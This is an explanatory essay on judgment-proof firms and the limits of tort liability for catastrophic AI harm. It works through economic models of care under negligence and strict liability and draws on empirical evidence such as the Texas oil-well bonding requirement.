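# Judgment-proof firms and the limits of after-the-fact liability for catastrophic AI harm

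## What is liability meant to do, and when is a firm judgment-proof?

A person or firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages for which it is legally liable. Lawyers have long used the term for uninsured drivers and penniless debtors. It is now used in the debate over artificial intelligence because advanced AI systems might contribute to harm, such as an engineered epidemic or the collapse of a power grid, that would cost more than any one company owns. The debate concerns frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In 2026, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, called advance regulation of their work "anemic" and expected ordinary accident law to govern most of it until that changed. Accident law works by making liable parties pay, so its effectiveness depends heavily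 on whether they can.

### The tort suit and its two aims

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue the wrongdoer in civil court. Careless injury is the most familiar example; others include deceit, battery and defamation. The two sides need not have dealt with each other before, so a pedestrian can sue a driver she has never met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains that the injured person (the plaintiff) brings the case herself, whereas the state prosecutes crimes, and that she need only show her claim is more probable than not. If she wins, the party she sued (the defendant) usually has to pay her money, called damages. Most suits settle before a verdict, for an amount that reflects what the parties think a court would have awarded.

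Liability suits aim to compensate victims and deter carelessness. They are an expensive way to compensate victims, as the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes complained in the nineteenth century. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Economists therefore tend to defend the system for its effect on behaviour.

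*The Judgment-Proof Society* (Gilles 2006) gives a simple example of that effect. A homeowner can spend $90 on clearing snow and ice. If he leaves the ice, a visitor has a 1 per cent chance of a fall that causes $20,000 of injury, an average loss of $200. Without liability, the visitor bears that loss and the homeowner saves $90 by leaving the ice. With liability, the homeowner bears the expected cost of $200, so it is cheaper for him to clear the path. Economists say that he has "internalised" the visitor's loss. A firm deciding whether to spend another month on safety tests makes the same comparison with larger sums.

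Liability lets those who could cause harm choose their own precautions, and some writers on AI see this as its main attraction. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) argues that AI companies are better placed than any regulator to find the right precautions, and that the people who most need protection are strangers to the company. A dissatisfied customer can put pressure on the company by going elsewhere. Someone whose identity an AI agent steals on another person's behalf can't do that, but the prospect of her lawsuit also puts pressure on the company.

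Some philosophers hold instead that a tort suit exists to put right what one particular person did to another, and that any deterrence is a side effect. This view is called corrective justice. The disagreement matters less here because, as Gilles points out, a judgment that nobody can collect also leaves the wrong unrepaired.

### Fault, strict liability and damages

The usual rule is negligence, or fault-based liability. The defendant pays only for harm he caused by taking less than due care, which is the level of precaution the court requires. The court compares him with a reasonable person, even if he did his best. In the leading English case, a farmer was warned that his hayrick might catch fire. He tried to reduce the danger but made it worse, and the fire spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable.

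The negligence inquiry is lenient in other respects. Weil observes that when the driver of a sport utility vehicle hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to others or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts in AI cases, similarly, to ask whether a company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system at all. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) add that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, though a new industry may have few settled standards to violate.

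Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm he causes however careful he was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite and one who keeps a pet tiger. Courts reserve the rule mainly for "abnormally dangerous" activities like these, which are uncommon and remain risky even when done carefully. Under negligence, victims bear the losses from accidents that due care does not prevent. Strict liability makes the firm pay for those accidents too, which gives even a careful firm a reason to ask whether the activity is worth pursuing, and on what scale. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in August 2026 that American courts are unlikely under current law to apply strict liability to AI makers, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*).

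Compensatory damages cover the victim's actual loss. Punitive damages are added to punish and deter, and are very rare outside the United States. They have an economic rationale as well as a moral one. Suppose a factory dumps waste at night and its victims trace the harm to it one time in four. If it pays only for the harm that is traced, it pays on average a quarter of the harm it causes. If the court multiplies each award by four, the factory pays on average for all of it. Shavell recommends the multiplier for harm that is easy to conceal, but sees no general case for it when everyone can tell who was responsible.

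### Rules that apply before the harm

Lawyers call this kind of liability "ex post", or after-the-fact, because it applies once somebody has suffered a loss. Under "ex ante", or advance, regulation, a legislature or agency sets safety standards or requires tests beforehand, and can penalise a firm that ignores them even if no accident follows. Licensing is the strictest form because it forbids an activity until an authority permits it. In the United States, for example, new prescription drugs need approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

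Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether the injurer would face a suit, and what each system costs to run. The first often favours liability, because a court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm, while a regulator must judge beforehand which precautions are worth their cost, usually with less information than the firm has. Liability can also be cheaper to run, since courts act only after an accident. The other two considerations favour regulation when the injurer could not pay or might escape suit. How the four balance for frontier AI is disputed. Weil would govern AI mainly through liability, while Ramakrishnan thinks liability is inadequate without strong advance rules.

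### Where the money comes from

A firm may have liability insurance, under which an insurer charges a premium and pays court judgments against the firm up to an agreed limit. These policies almost always exclude intentional wrongs, and some jurisdictions forbid insuring against punitive damages. The firm pays anything above the limit from its own assets.

A firm's shareholders have limited liability. If the firm fails, they lose the value of their shares, but with rare exceptions its creditors cannot go after their houses or other investments. Limited liability protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts in the same way, so a wealthy group can place a hazardous business in a subsidiary that owns very little. Gilles recounts that the bankruptcy scholar Lynn LoPucki predicted in 1996 that large corporations would increasingly escape liability through such arrangements. Other scholars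 of corporate law doubted this, and the debate continued for years.

When a company owes more than it owns, a bankruptcy court divides what is left in a set order. Lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as a mortgage on a data centre, are paid first from those assets. Accident victims are usually unsecured creditors, who share the remainder in proportion to what the company owes them. If $1 billion remains for $10 billion of such claims, each victim receives ten cents on the dollar. If the company then closes, nobody is left to pay the other ninety. It can instead stay in business by reorganising under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, but the court-approved plan generally cancels the unpaid balance.

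### Being judgment-proof

An uninsured driver with $20,000 in savings runs a red light and causes $100,000 of injury. The victim sues, wins and collects $20,000 at most. Gilles uses the same sums and calls such a person 80 per cent judgment-proof. The driver would be 98 per cent judgment-proof if the injury came to $1 million, and not judgment-proof at all if it came to $10,000.

Whether someone is judgment-proof depends on their assets relative to the harm they might cause, so even a large company can be judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), which established the framework for most later work, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident there could cost billions, but the utility can lose at most $100 million, and it may decide to build for that reason alone.

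Legal dictionaries define "judgment-proof" more narrowly than economists do. FindLaw's *Judgment-Proof* applies the term only to debtors from whom a creditor can recover nothing, because they have no property, their property is outside the court's jurisdiction, or a statute protects it. The economists' definition also includes debtors who can pay only part of what they owe, so it is better suited to catastrophic harm. Still, the legal definition is a useful reminder that wealth counts only if a court can reach it. Gilles argues that most Americans, though not poor, are judgment-proof because the law shelters much of their income, their homes and their retirement savings from people who win judgments against them.

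### Three ways to escape payment

A firm can avoid paying for harm if it lacks the money or if nobody sues it successfully. The victim may not know who hurt her, or the injury may come to light after the legal deadline for suing. The claim may also be too small to interest a lawyer; Gilles puts the practical minimum in the United States at roughly $5,000. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a person who never learns that a criminal used an AI system to help steal their bank login. In the most extreme case, the harm destroys the courts or leaves nobody alive to bring a claim.

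*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, shows that lack of money and escape from suit are different problems, though economists long treated them as the same. A firm that lacks money pays in full up to the value of its assets and pays nothing for harm beyond that. Escape from suit reduces payment proportionally, so a firm that victims catch one time in four pays on average a quarter of the harm it does, whether the harm is large or small. Punitive damages can correct this proportional reduction, as with the factory that dumps at night, but they bring in no more money when the judgment already exceeds everything the firm owns.

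A bankrupt firm at least loses the assets it had, but if no court survives, a firm pays no damages however wealthy it is, and larger reserves or better insurance would not change that.

This section focuses on lack of money and the loss of courts or claimants, because both become more likely as the harm grows. Harm is uncollectable if no judgment for it could be enforced, either because it exceeds all assets and insurance or because it leaves no working court or claimant. Escape from suit is mostly a problem with smaller or better hidden injuries, but it can also happen with large ones. For example, investigators might never discover that the person who created an epidemic had help from an AI model, and then even a developer with ample funds would pay nothing.

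### Too little care and unpaid victims

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) distinguishes two failures that follow when a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes. One is underdeterrence, in which the firm takes too little care because it does not bear losses beyond its means. The other is undercompensation, in which victims go partly or wholly unpaid.

Both failures appear in the case of the icy path. If a court could reach less than $9,000 of the homeowner's property, his expected liability is under $90, which is less than the price of clearing the snow, so he may leave the ice where it is. A visitor who falls then recovers less than $9,000 of a $20,000 loss. A victim goes unpaid only if an accident happens, but the homeowner's incentive to take care is weakened every winter, so the problem can exist for years before any judgment goes unpaid. How far care drops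 as assets shrink depends on the liability rule, and working it out requires a formal model.

A remedy can improve deterrence without compensating victims, or compensate victims without improving deterrence. The threat of prison might make managers careful when their company has too little to lose, but it pays victims nothing. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) presents no-fault compensation schemes as a way to bring swift relief to people harmed by AI agents, without anyone having to establish blame. But if taxpayers fund such a scheme, or if every firm pays the same levy regardless of its behavior, the scheme gives a careless developer no additional reason to be careful.

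Compulsory insurance makes money available to victims up to the limit of the cover, but it can also make firms less careful. According to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), the requirement tends to improve care if insurers can observe how careful a firm is and charge accordingly. Otherwise it tends to weaken care, because a firm that used to risk its own assets now has an insurer to bear the loss.

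## How does a limit on what a firm can pay change its care?

A firm with $20 billion of assets loses the same amount whether it causes $100 billion of harm or $1 trillion. In Shavell's 1986 model, this limit leads firms with too few assets to take too little care under both strict liability and negligence, but negligence keeps a firm careful down to a lower level of assets. Later economists altered the model's assumptions and found that the advantage of negligence depends mainly on how courts decide what caused an accident.

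### The model

The firm chooses how much to spend on care, x. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the last. An accident does harm h, which exceeds the firm's assets, y. The firm has no insurance. Shavell found in 2005 that the effect of insurance on care depends on what the insurer can observe. For simplicity, the firm cares only about its average costs, though Shavell's 1986 model also covers people who dislike risk.

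Society bears both the cost of care, x, and the expected harm, p(x)h, so the best level of care, x*, minimizes x + p(x)h. At x*, the last dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar, so spending more would cost more than it saved. In symbols, −p′(x*)h = 1, where p′ is the rate at which the probability of harm changes with spending on care.

A strictly liable firm pays after every accident, but never more than it has. It chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x)·min(h, y), where p(x) is the probability of an accident, h is the harm and y is the firm's assets. Since y is smaller than h, the firm stops spending at the point where −p′(x)y = 1, which is less than the best amount for society. If the firm has assets worth a fifth of the harm it might cause, it will pay at most 20 cents for a reduction in risk that is worth a dollar to society. Care rises with assets, and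 a firm with very few assets may take none.

Under negligence, if the court sets due care at x*, a firm that spends x* owes nothing more. A firm that spends less expects to pay x + p(x)y, like a strictly liable one. The firm will therefore take due care as long as x* is the smaller sum. When its assets equal the harm h, due care is much cheaper because it removes the entire expected claim, including the part from accidents that reasonable care would not prevent. The firm's assets can therefore fall some way below h before taking less than due care becomes cheaper. Below that point, the firm takes only as much care as it would under strict liability.

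### A worked example

Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm, and a $300 million precaution would cut its probability from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Expected harm would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion, so society would save $1 billion by spending $300 million.

A strictly liable firm expects to lose 2 per cent of its assets without the precaution and 1 per cent with it, so the saving covers the precaution's $300 million cost only if the firm has at least $30 billion. A firm liable in negligence also expects to lose 2 per cent without the precaution, but nothing with it, so its saving reaches $300 million at $15 billion in assets. A firm with assets between $15 billion and $30 billion therefore takes the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability. Below $15 billion, a firm doesn't take it under either rule. Shavell gave this inability to pay as one reason for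 regulation in 1984.

*Insolvency and Biased Standards* (Stremitzer and Tabbach, 2009) gives a formula for the lower threshold: the money a firm saves by being careless, divided by the probability of an accident if it is careless. Here, that is $300 million divided by 2 per cent, or $15 billion. If a firm can be careless in several ways, the threshold is the largest result. The paper suggests that legislators could use this figure when deciding how much capital or insurance to require in an industry.

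A strictly liable firm with $30 billion in assets buys this precaution, even though it could pay for less than a third of the harm, because the precaution costs so little compared with the expected harm it prevents. If the precaution cost $900 million, it would still be worthwhile for society, but a strictly liable firm would need $90 billion in assets to have reason to buy it, and a firm liable in negligence would need $45 billion. As a firm's assets shrink, it gives up the more expensive precautions first.

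Ganuza and Gomez (2004), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, analyse a case in which a firm chooses from a continuous range of precautions and each halving of the accident probability costs the same amount. Under their formula, a strictly liable firm with assets worth a tenth of the harm it might cause leaves the accident probability ten times as high as it should be. A negligence rule leads any firm with assets worth at least 37 per cent of the harm to take the right level of care. These figures depend on a convenient choice of formula, and another formula could give quite different ones.

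Accidents also vary in size, and a firm pays in full for those it can afford. *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) allows for this by averaging what the firm would actually pay. Suppose nine accidents in ten cost $1 billion and the tenth costs $1 trillion. The average harm is about $101 billion, but a firm with $20 billion pays only $2.9 billion on average, less than 3 per cent of the harm. The smaller accidents give the firm a reason to take precautions that work against accidents of every size, but no additional reason to take a precaution that works only against the largest.

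### Precautions that limit the damage

The $300 million precaution makes an accident less likely. Other precautions, such as lifeboats, only reduce the harm if one happens. For an AI developer, this might be a reliable way to shut down a system that has started to cause damage. The gap between strict liability and negligence is much wider for precautions of this kind.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing $1 trillion, and a $10 million measure would reduce the loss to $100 billion. The measure saves society $9 billion in expectation, 900 times its cost. A strictly liable firm with $20 billion gains nothing from it, because the firm would lose everything in either case and its expected liability is $200 million with or without the measure. Under negligence, if a court would have required the measure, the firm can avoid that $200 million expected liability by spending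 $10 million, so it will take the measure.

Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that a strictly liable firm takes either the best level of care to limit the harm or none at all. If it expects to be insolvent after an accident, it spends nothing, because it would lose the same amount either way. It takes the best level of care only if its assets exceed the harm that would remain despite the measure, plus the cost of the measure divided by the probability of an accident. In the example, that is $100 billion plus $1 billion. Under negligence, the remaining harm is not counted, so $1 billion is enough.

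*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) makes the same contrast with smaller numbers. A firm with assets of 100 has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 120. If carelessness doubles either the probability or the size of the harm, expected harm rises by 12. The firm bears 10 of that increase if the probability doubles, but none of it if the size doubles. Many real precautions reduce both the probability and the size of harm. For example, a motorist who slows down is less likely to hit someone and will do less damage if she does.

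A strictly liable firm may also choose the wrong mix of precautions. A shipowner might leave out the lifeboats and spend too much on radar, because most of the extra harm from having no lifeboats falls on the victims, while the owner still gains from avoiding a shipwreck. The owner overspends on radar only if the firm's assets exceed the harm a wreck would cause even with proper lifeboats. A poorer firm spends too little on radar as well.

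### Whether to undertake the activity at all

A firm decides whether to undertake an activity and on what scale, as well as how carefully to do it. In the first example, a firm that takes the $300 million precaution still has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion accident, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. The precaution and the expected loss together cost society $1.3 billion, so the activity is worth undertaking only if its benefits exceed its ordinary expenses by more than that.

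A firm liable in negligence that has at least $15 billion pays the $300 million and owes nothing else. It will go ahead for any profit above $300 million and leave its victims to bear the other $1 billion. A firm with $500 billion would make the same decision, because negligence law requires only due care. Shavell's 2005 survey suggests that courts define negligence this narrowly because it would be hard for them to determine the right amount of an activity. The same gap would appear in AI cases if, as Weil expects, courts do not ask whether a company should have built a system at all.

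Strict liability closes the gap for a firm that can pay. With $100 billion, the firm faces the full $1.3 billion and goes ahead only if the activity is worth that much. With $20 billion, it skips the precaution, expects to lose 2 per cent of its assets, or $400 million, and goes ahead for any profit above that. Strict liability then discourages the activity only slightly more than negligence would, and it no longer leads the firm to take the precaution. The usual argument for strict liability is that it makes a firm consider whether the activity is worth its risks, but this argument is much weaker when the firm can pay only a small part of the harm.

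### What the court has to know

Under negligence, a court must determine the right level of care and what the firm did, as well as measure the harm. Shavell points out in his survey that any precaution a court cannot observe falls outside the standard of due care. A firm that neglects such a precaution therefore still escapes liability. For example, a court can find out how fast a driver was going but not how often she looked in the mirror. Similarly, it might establish that a company ran a required test but not how seriously the staff took the results.

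Courts can also set the standard of care too high or too low. Stremitzer and Tabbach expect them to set it too high more often than too low, partly because carelessness looks more obvious once people know an accident followed. Suppose a court requires $500 million of spending on precautions when only the first $300 million does any good. Only firms with at least $25 billion then find it worthwhile to comply. A firm with $20 billion, which would have met the correct standard, now takes no precaution. If the court demands too little, firms do only what it requires.

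A firm with $10 billion that faces an expected liability of $200 million will spend up to that amount to avoid it. If the legal standard costs $300 million to meet, the firm will take no care. A court would get more care by requiring only partial measures that cost $200 million, if such measures existed. Ganuza and Gomez therefore propose setting due care at the lower of two levels: the best level for society and the highest level the firm would choose to meet. This reasoning is sound if the firm's wealth is fixed, but a firm that knew courts would require less care from it if it had less wealth would have a reason to reduce its assets.

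Negligence also works only if victims sue and can prove their case. If they succeed half the time, both thresholds in the first example double, to $30 billion under negligence and $60 billion under strict liability. If they succeed one time in four, the negligence threshold rises to $60 billion, and under strict liability the precaution is not worth buying even for a firm that could pay every claim.

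### Did the carelessness cause the accident?

In Shavell's model, a careless firm pays for every accident it has. In law, the carelessness must also have caused the harm. Stremitzer and Tabbach use an example from the legal scholar Kahan, in which the owner of a cricket ground should build a ten-foot fence but builds a nine-foot one. He is liable if a ball clears the fence at nine and a half feet and hurts someone, but not if it passes at twelve feet, because a ten-foot fence would not have stopped it either.

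In the first example, a careless firm has a 2 per cent chance of an accident and a careful one has a 1 per cent chance, so half of the careless firm's accidents would have happened anyway. If a court could identify those accidents, the firm would pay only for the others. Its expected liability would fall from 2 per cent of its assets to 1 per cent, and it would need $30 billion in assets before the precaution was worth buying, as under strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan prove that this causation test removes the whole advantage of negligence over strict liability for any precaution that makes accidents less likely and whose cost does not reduce what the firm could pay in damages.

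The test does not weaken negligence's advantage in this way for precautions that limit harm. A firm that failed to buy the $10 million measure would owe only the additional $900 billion, but that is still far more than the $20 billion it has, so it would lose everything. Negligence's advantage is therefore most reliable for measures that contain an accident after it starts.

Courts can seldom tell which accidents due care would have prevented, and they deal with the uncertainty in different ways. The choice matters a great deal in the $300 million example:

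| Rule | Assets at which the firm takes the precaution |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | $30 billion |
| Negligence: a careless firm pays for every accident | $15 billion |
| Negligence: a careless firm pays only for accidents that due care would have prevented | $30 billion |
| Negligence: a careless firm pays in full if its carelessness more likely than not caused the accident | No amount is enough |
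| Negligence: a careless firm pays a share equal to the probability that it caused the accident | $15 billion |

The probability that carelessness caused the accident is exactly 50 per cent, so under the "more likely than not" rule the victims lose every case and the firm has no reason to take care. If the precaution had cut the risk to 0.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the probability would be 55 per cent and the firm would pay in full. Whether the rule deters anyone therefore depends on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, which no expert could measure for a rare catastrophe.

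Some courts are more generous to victims. Stremitzer and Tabbach cite *Evers v. Dollinger* (1984), in which a doctor's negligence had increased a patient's risk of the harm she later suffered. The New Jersey Supreme Court let the jury decide whether the added risk was a substantial factor in causing the harm. German courts require a grossly negligent defendant to prove that the negligence did not cause the harm. If courts treated AI developers the same way, the threshold would be close to Shavell's $15 billion.

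Stremitzer and Tabbach prefer the rule in the last row, which lawyers call proportional liability. Under this rule, the firm in the example would owe half the harm, or $50 billion. A firm with $15 billion would still lose everything, so the smaller claim would deter it just as much. Stremitzer and Tabbach also find that the rule distorts care less than the alternatives when courts set the standard of due care too high.

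### When care and damages come out of the same assets

Shavell assumed that taking care does not reduce the money available for damages. This is true of a driver who takes care by watching the road, and close to true of any firm whose liability the law caps at a fixed sum. The assumption is a poor fit for a company that pays for its precautions in cash, because money spent on safety tests is no longer available when victims sue.

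Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that a strictly liable firm that cannot pay for all the harm it causes may take too little care or too much, and that a richer firm is not always more careful than a poorer one. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain why. If an accident would take all the firm's remaining money, a dollar already spent on care is a dollar the victims cannot collect. The firm would have lost that dollar anyway if an accident happened, so if p is the probability of an accident, a dollar of care costs the firm only 1 − p dollars. At a 10 per cent risk, it costs the firm 90 cents, and the victims in effect pay the other ten. This discount can push care above the level that is best for society.

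For rare catastrophes the discount is small. At a 1 per cent risk it is one cent in the dollar, which in the first example lowers the threshold under strict liability from $30 billion to $29.7 billion. Miceli and Segerson's equations also imply that a firm takes too much care only if the assets left after paying for its precautions exceed a share 1 − p of the harm, or 99 per cent at a 1 per cent risk. A firm that could pay only a fifth of the damages still takes too little care. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest find that the poorest firms may take even less care than in Shavell's model, because they have so little to spend, and that the discount never leads an insolvent firm to buy precautions that reduce only the size of the harm.

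Economists disagree about how the change affects the choice between liability rules. Miceli and Segerson find that negligence still secures proper care over a wider range of assets than strict liability does. In *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, MacMinn (2002) finds instead that when care costs money, a corporation takes more of it under strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan trace MacMinn's result to causation. If a careless firm pays only for accidents that due care would have prevented, it pays less often than a strictly liable firm and so gets less of the discount on care.

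The reversal is small in the first example. With that causation test and care paid for in cash, a strictly liable firm buys the precaution if it has at least $29.7 billion in assets, and a firm liable in negligence buys it if it has at least $30 billion. The reversal therefore affects only firms between those two thresholds. The causation test alone raised the negligence threshold from $15 billion to $30 billion. For a rare and very large harm, then, the legal test of causation matters far more than whether a firm pays for care out of the assets its victims could claim.

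In Miceli and Segerson's model, victims sue only if the firm has more left than the two sides would spend on the case. A firm near that point may therefore spend extra on care so that it has too little left to be worth suing. This could affect a subsidiary that owns very little, but probably not a company with billions.

All these calculations take the firm's assets as given, although firms have some control over them. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, study an entrepreneur who must borrow to finance a dangerous business and chooses secured debt because secured lenders are paid before accident victims. Such borrowing can lead a firm to skip a precaution it would otherwise take. If a firm with $20 billion of assets owes $8 billion to secured lenders, its shareholders have $12 billion to lose. Two per cent of $12 billion is $240 million, so the firm would no longer buy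 the $300 million precaution, even under the most favourable version of negligence.

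## Do firms that cannot pay really take more risk?

Small firms in hazardous industries often have worse safety records than large ones, but that does not prove Shavell right, because small firms may also have less experience or skill. A fair test needs a change in what firms stand to lose that is unrelated to their competence. Texas made such a change in 2002, when it began requiring a bond from every oil and gas producer. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) found that many small producers then left the business, and that pollution and abandoned wells became less common.

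### Oil and gas wells in Texas

An old oil or gas well can leak into groundwater unless its owner plugs it with cement. Plugging costs thousands of dollars, and an owner who closes the company first avoids the bill. The state must then plug the "orphan" well with public money. Texas had about 5,300 producers in 2001, most with revenue below $1 million a year, according to Boomhower's 2015 thesis, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*. In 2001 and 2002, the state did not collect about two-thirds of the fines it imposed for breaking its oil and gas rules, usually because the company had closed and had no assets left.

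Before 2002, a producer with a clean record could pay $100 a year instead of posting a bond, and most did. The new law ended that option. A firm with up to ten wells could comply with a $25,000 bond, while a firm with more than 100 wells needed $250,000. Nearly all bonded firms bought the bond from an insurer. The insurer promised to pay the state up to the bond amount for pollution the firm left behind, and could then pursue the firm for the money. A safe and solvent firm usually paid 1 to 2.5 per cent of the bond each year, or $250 to $625 for a $25,000 bond. A firm that looked risky might pay 15 per cent, or $3,750, and have to put up collateral.

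Each producer renewed its licence every year, in a month that depended on when it had first applied. The bond became compulsory at a firm's first renewal from March 2002 onwards, so one firm might need it immediately while a similar firm had until the following February. To measure exits from the industry, Boomhower compared firms due to renew shortly before March 2002 with firms due shortly after. To measure output, he compared firms that already needed a bond with firms that had not yet reached their renewal month.

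Boomhower reports in the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* that the requirement raised the share of firms leaving at renewal by 5.3 to 6.6 percentage points, from about 10 per cent. The yearly exit rate rose from 16.5 to 28.3 per cent among the smallest fifth of producers, but only from 7.0 to 7.1 per cent among the largest fifth. In the thesis, the firms that left had 42 per cent more rule violations per well than those that stayed, and about 88 per cent of their leases passed to other operators. Among the firms that stayed, the smallest four-fifths cut their output by about 5 per cent.

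Environmental damage fell too. Departing firms left 65 per cent fewer orphan wells for each lease they had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25 per cent, and blowouts, in which a crew loses control of a well's pressure, fell by 69 per cent. The American Economic Association's *Risky Business* (2019) points out that the improvement in violations came from small drillers, while large ones hardly changed. Shavell's model predicts this pattern, since a bond gives a large firm that could already pay for its accidents no new reason to take care.

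These environmental figures are less certain than the figures for departures and output. Blowouts and violations are too rare to compare month by month, so Boomhower compared several years before the law with several years after it, and something else might have changed in between. He looked for other new Texas rules and found only procedural ones. When he also used Louisiana, which had no such reform, as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51 per cent, which is still a large effect for a bond that cost most firms a few hundred dollars a year.

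The thesis suggests that violations fell both because the worst firms left and because the rest became more careful. Violations per well fell by 19 per cent overall and by 16 per cent among firms that stayed, although these estimates are imprecise.

The bonds were too small to end the problem. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that nearly 8,900 inactive wells in the state had no owner because the company was bankrupt or no longer existed. A firm with 100 wells posts about $2,500 for each, but a typical abandoned well costs $20,000 to $40,000 to plug and clean up, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. The research institute IEEFA puts the state's average plugging cost in 2026 at $55,629. A company with many worn-out wells can still gain by walking away from them.

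### Do large companies hand dangerous work to small ones?

Most Texas producers were small to begin with, but a large company can respond to liability by passing its most dangerous work to a firm with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for this in industries where workers might develop cancer or other diseases decades after exposure. Companies in these industries have a strong motive to avoid liability because the damages are large, and they have plenty of time to do so before anybody sues.

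American liability rules for these hazards became tougher in the early 1970s. Ringleb and Wiggins ran a regression on small firms' entry into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked the tougher rules to a rise in the number of small corporations starting up in risky sectors. Che and Spier report the effect as a 20 per cent increase in the number of small corporations.

The weakness of this design is that it compares industries that differ in many ways besides danger. For example, the federal government also began to regulate workplace safety in the early 1970s. If the new rules were harder on large employers, small firms would have multiplied in the same sectors even without liability. Boomhower raises the general objection in his thesis, and it was one of his reasons for studying a single industry in a single state.

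Later work supports part of the claim. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (1999) studied toxic spills between 1987 and 1995, when many American states made polluters strictly liable for clean-up. They found that strict liability made spills less severe, after allowing for the fact that states with serious spills were the most likely to adopt it. Without that adjustment, the laws seemed to do no good. Alberini and Austin also found signs that riskier processes had moved to small firms, which strict liability affects less. In the abstract of a later version, however, they add that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown.

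In *Liability and organizational choice*, Brooks (2002) found the opposite of what Ringleb and Wiggins would predict. Liability for oil spills rose after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and oil companies contracted out less of their work. Brooks argues that a nearly insolvent contractor takes poor care, and the resulting accidents can cost the hiring company more than it saves by contracting out. If so, outsourcing dangerous work pays only when victims have little chance of holding the hiring company liable.

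### Subsidiaries and secured loans

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust soon covered the floor of the plant, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. Alberini and Austin recount that the Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, which the company, then worth $32, never paid.

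A subsidiary gives its parent similar protection without the need to find a contractor. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2018) studied the effect of a Supreme Court decision that made it harder, in some parts of the United States, to make a parent company pay for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9 per cent. The plants seem to have spent less on pollution control; their production did not increase. Plants without a parent showed no such rise in emissions, so a local economic boom is an unlikely explanation. The effect is modest, but it appeared in ordinary industrial plants rather than shell companies.

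Firms can also use secured borrowing to leave less for victims to collect. In the 1990s, many people injured by New York taxis won in court but could not collect. Che and Spier describe a man left permanently disabled who won $3.2 million from a jury and settled for $132,000. Taxis carried little insurance, and an owner's main asset was his medallion, a city permit worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed so much against their medallions that little remained for victims. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies with two or three medallions each.

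Borrowing shields an asset only if the cash then leaves the company, for example as dividends or salaries, because otherwise the victims can take the cash instead. Scholars dispute how often companies do any of this to avoid liability. In *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*, Schwarcz reports the law professor James White's argument that the data showed no increase in judgment-proofing, and shares White's doubts about LoPucki's prediction.

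### Should victims be paid before lenders?

One remedy is to let accident victims collect before secured lenders do. Che and Spier test it with an imaginary taxi owner who needs a $300 loan to buy a medallion, which keeps its value and brings in another $200. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. The owner can cut the risk of an accident from 20 per cent to 10 per cent by making an effort that he would pay $18 to avoid. This reduces expected harm by $100, but he will make the effort only if he has more than $180 of his own to lose.

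| Who collects first | What the owner borrows | What he can lose | Does he take care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders, without limit | $500 | Nothing | No |
| Victims | $300 | At most $167 | No |
| Lenders for the first $300, then victims | $300 | $200 | Yes |

When lenders always come first, the owner borrows against everything he has, spends the money and leaves nothing for victims to take. Ranking victims first stops this, because after an accident they can take the medallion and the $200 however much he has borrowed. But the lender would then lose his $300, so he asks for at least $333 back to cover the risk, which leaves the owner with too little at stake to take care. Che and Spier therefore prefer a cap, under which lenders collect first on the amount the business needs to borrow and any further loan ranks behind the victims.

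In the full model, ranking victims first is better than having no rule, and it produces the right level of care if the firm could always repay its loan and compensate its victims. If the harm could be too large for the firm to do both, as in a catastrophe, the firm takes too little care. This shortfall shrinks as accidents become rarer. If the taxi owner's risk were 1 per cent, the lender would ask for only $303, and the owner would keep $197 at stake. For rare disasters, ranking victims first may work nearly as well as the cap, which would require a regulator to know how much each firm needs to borrow.

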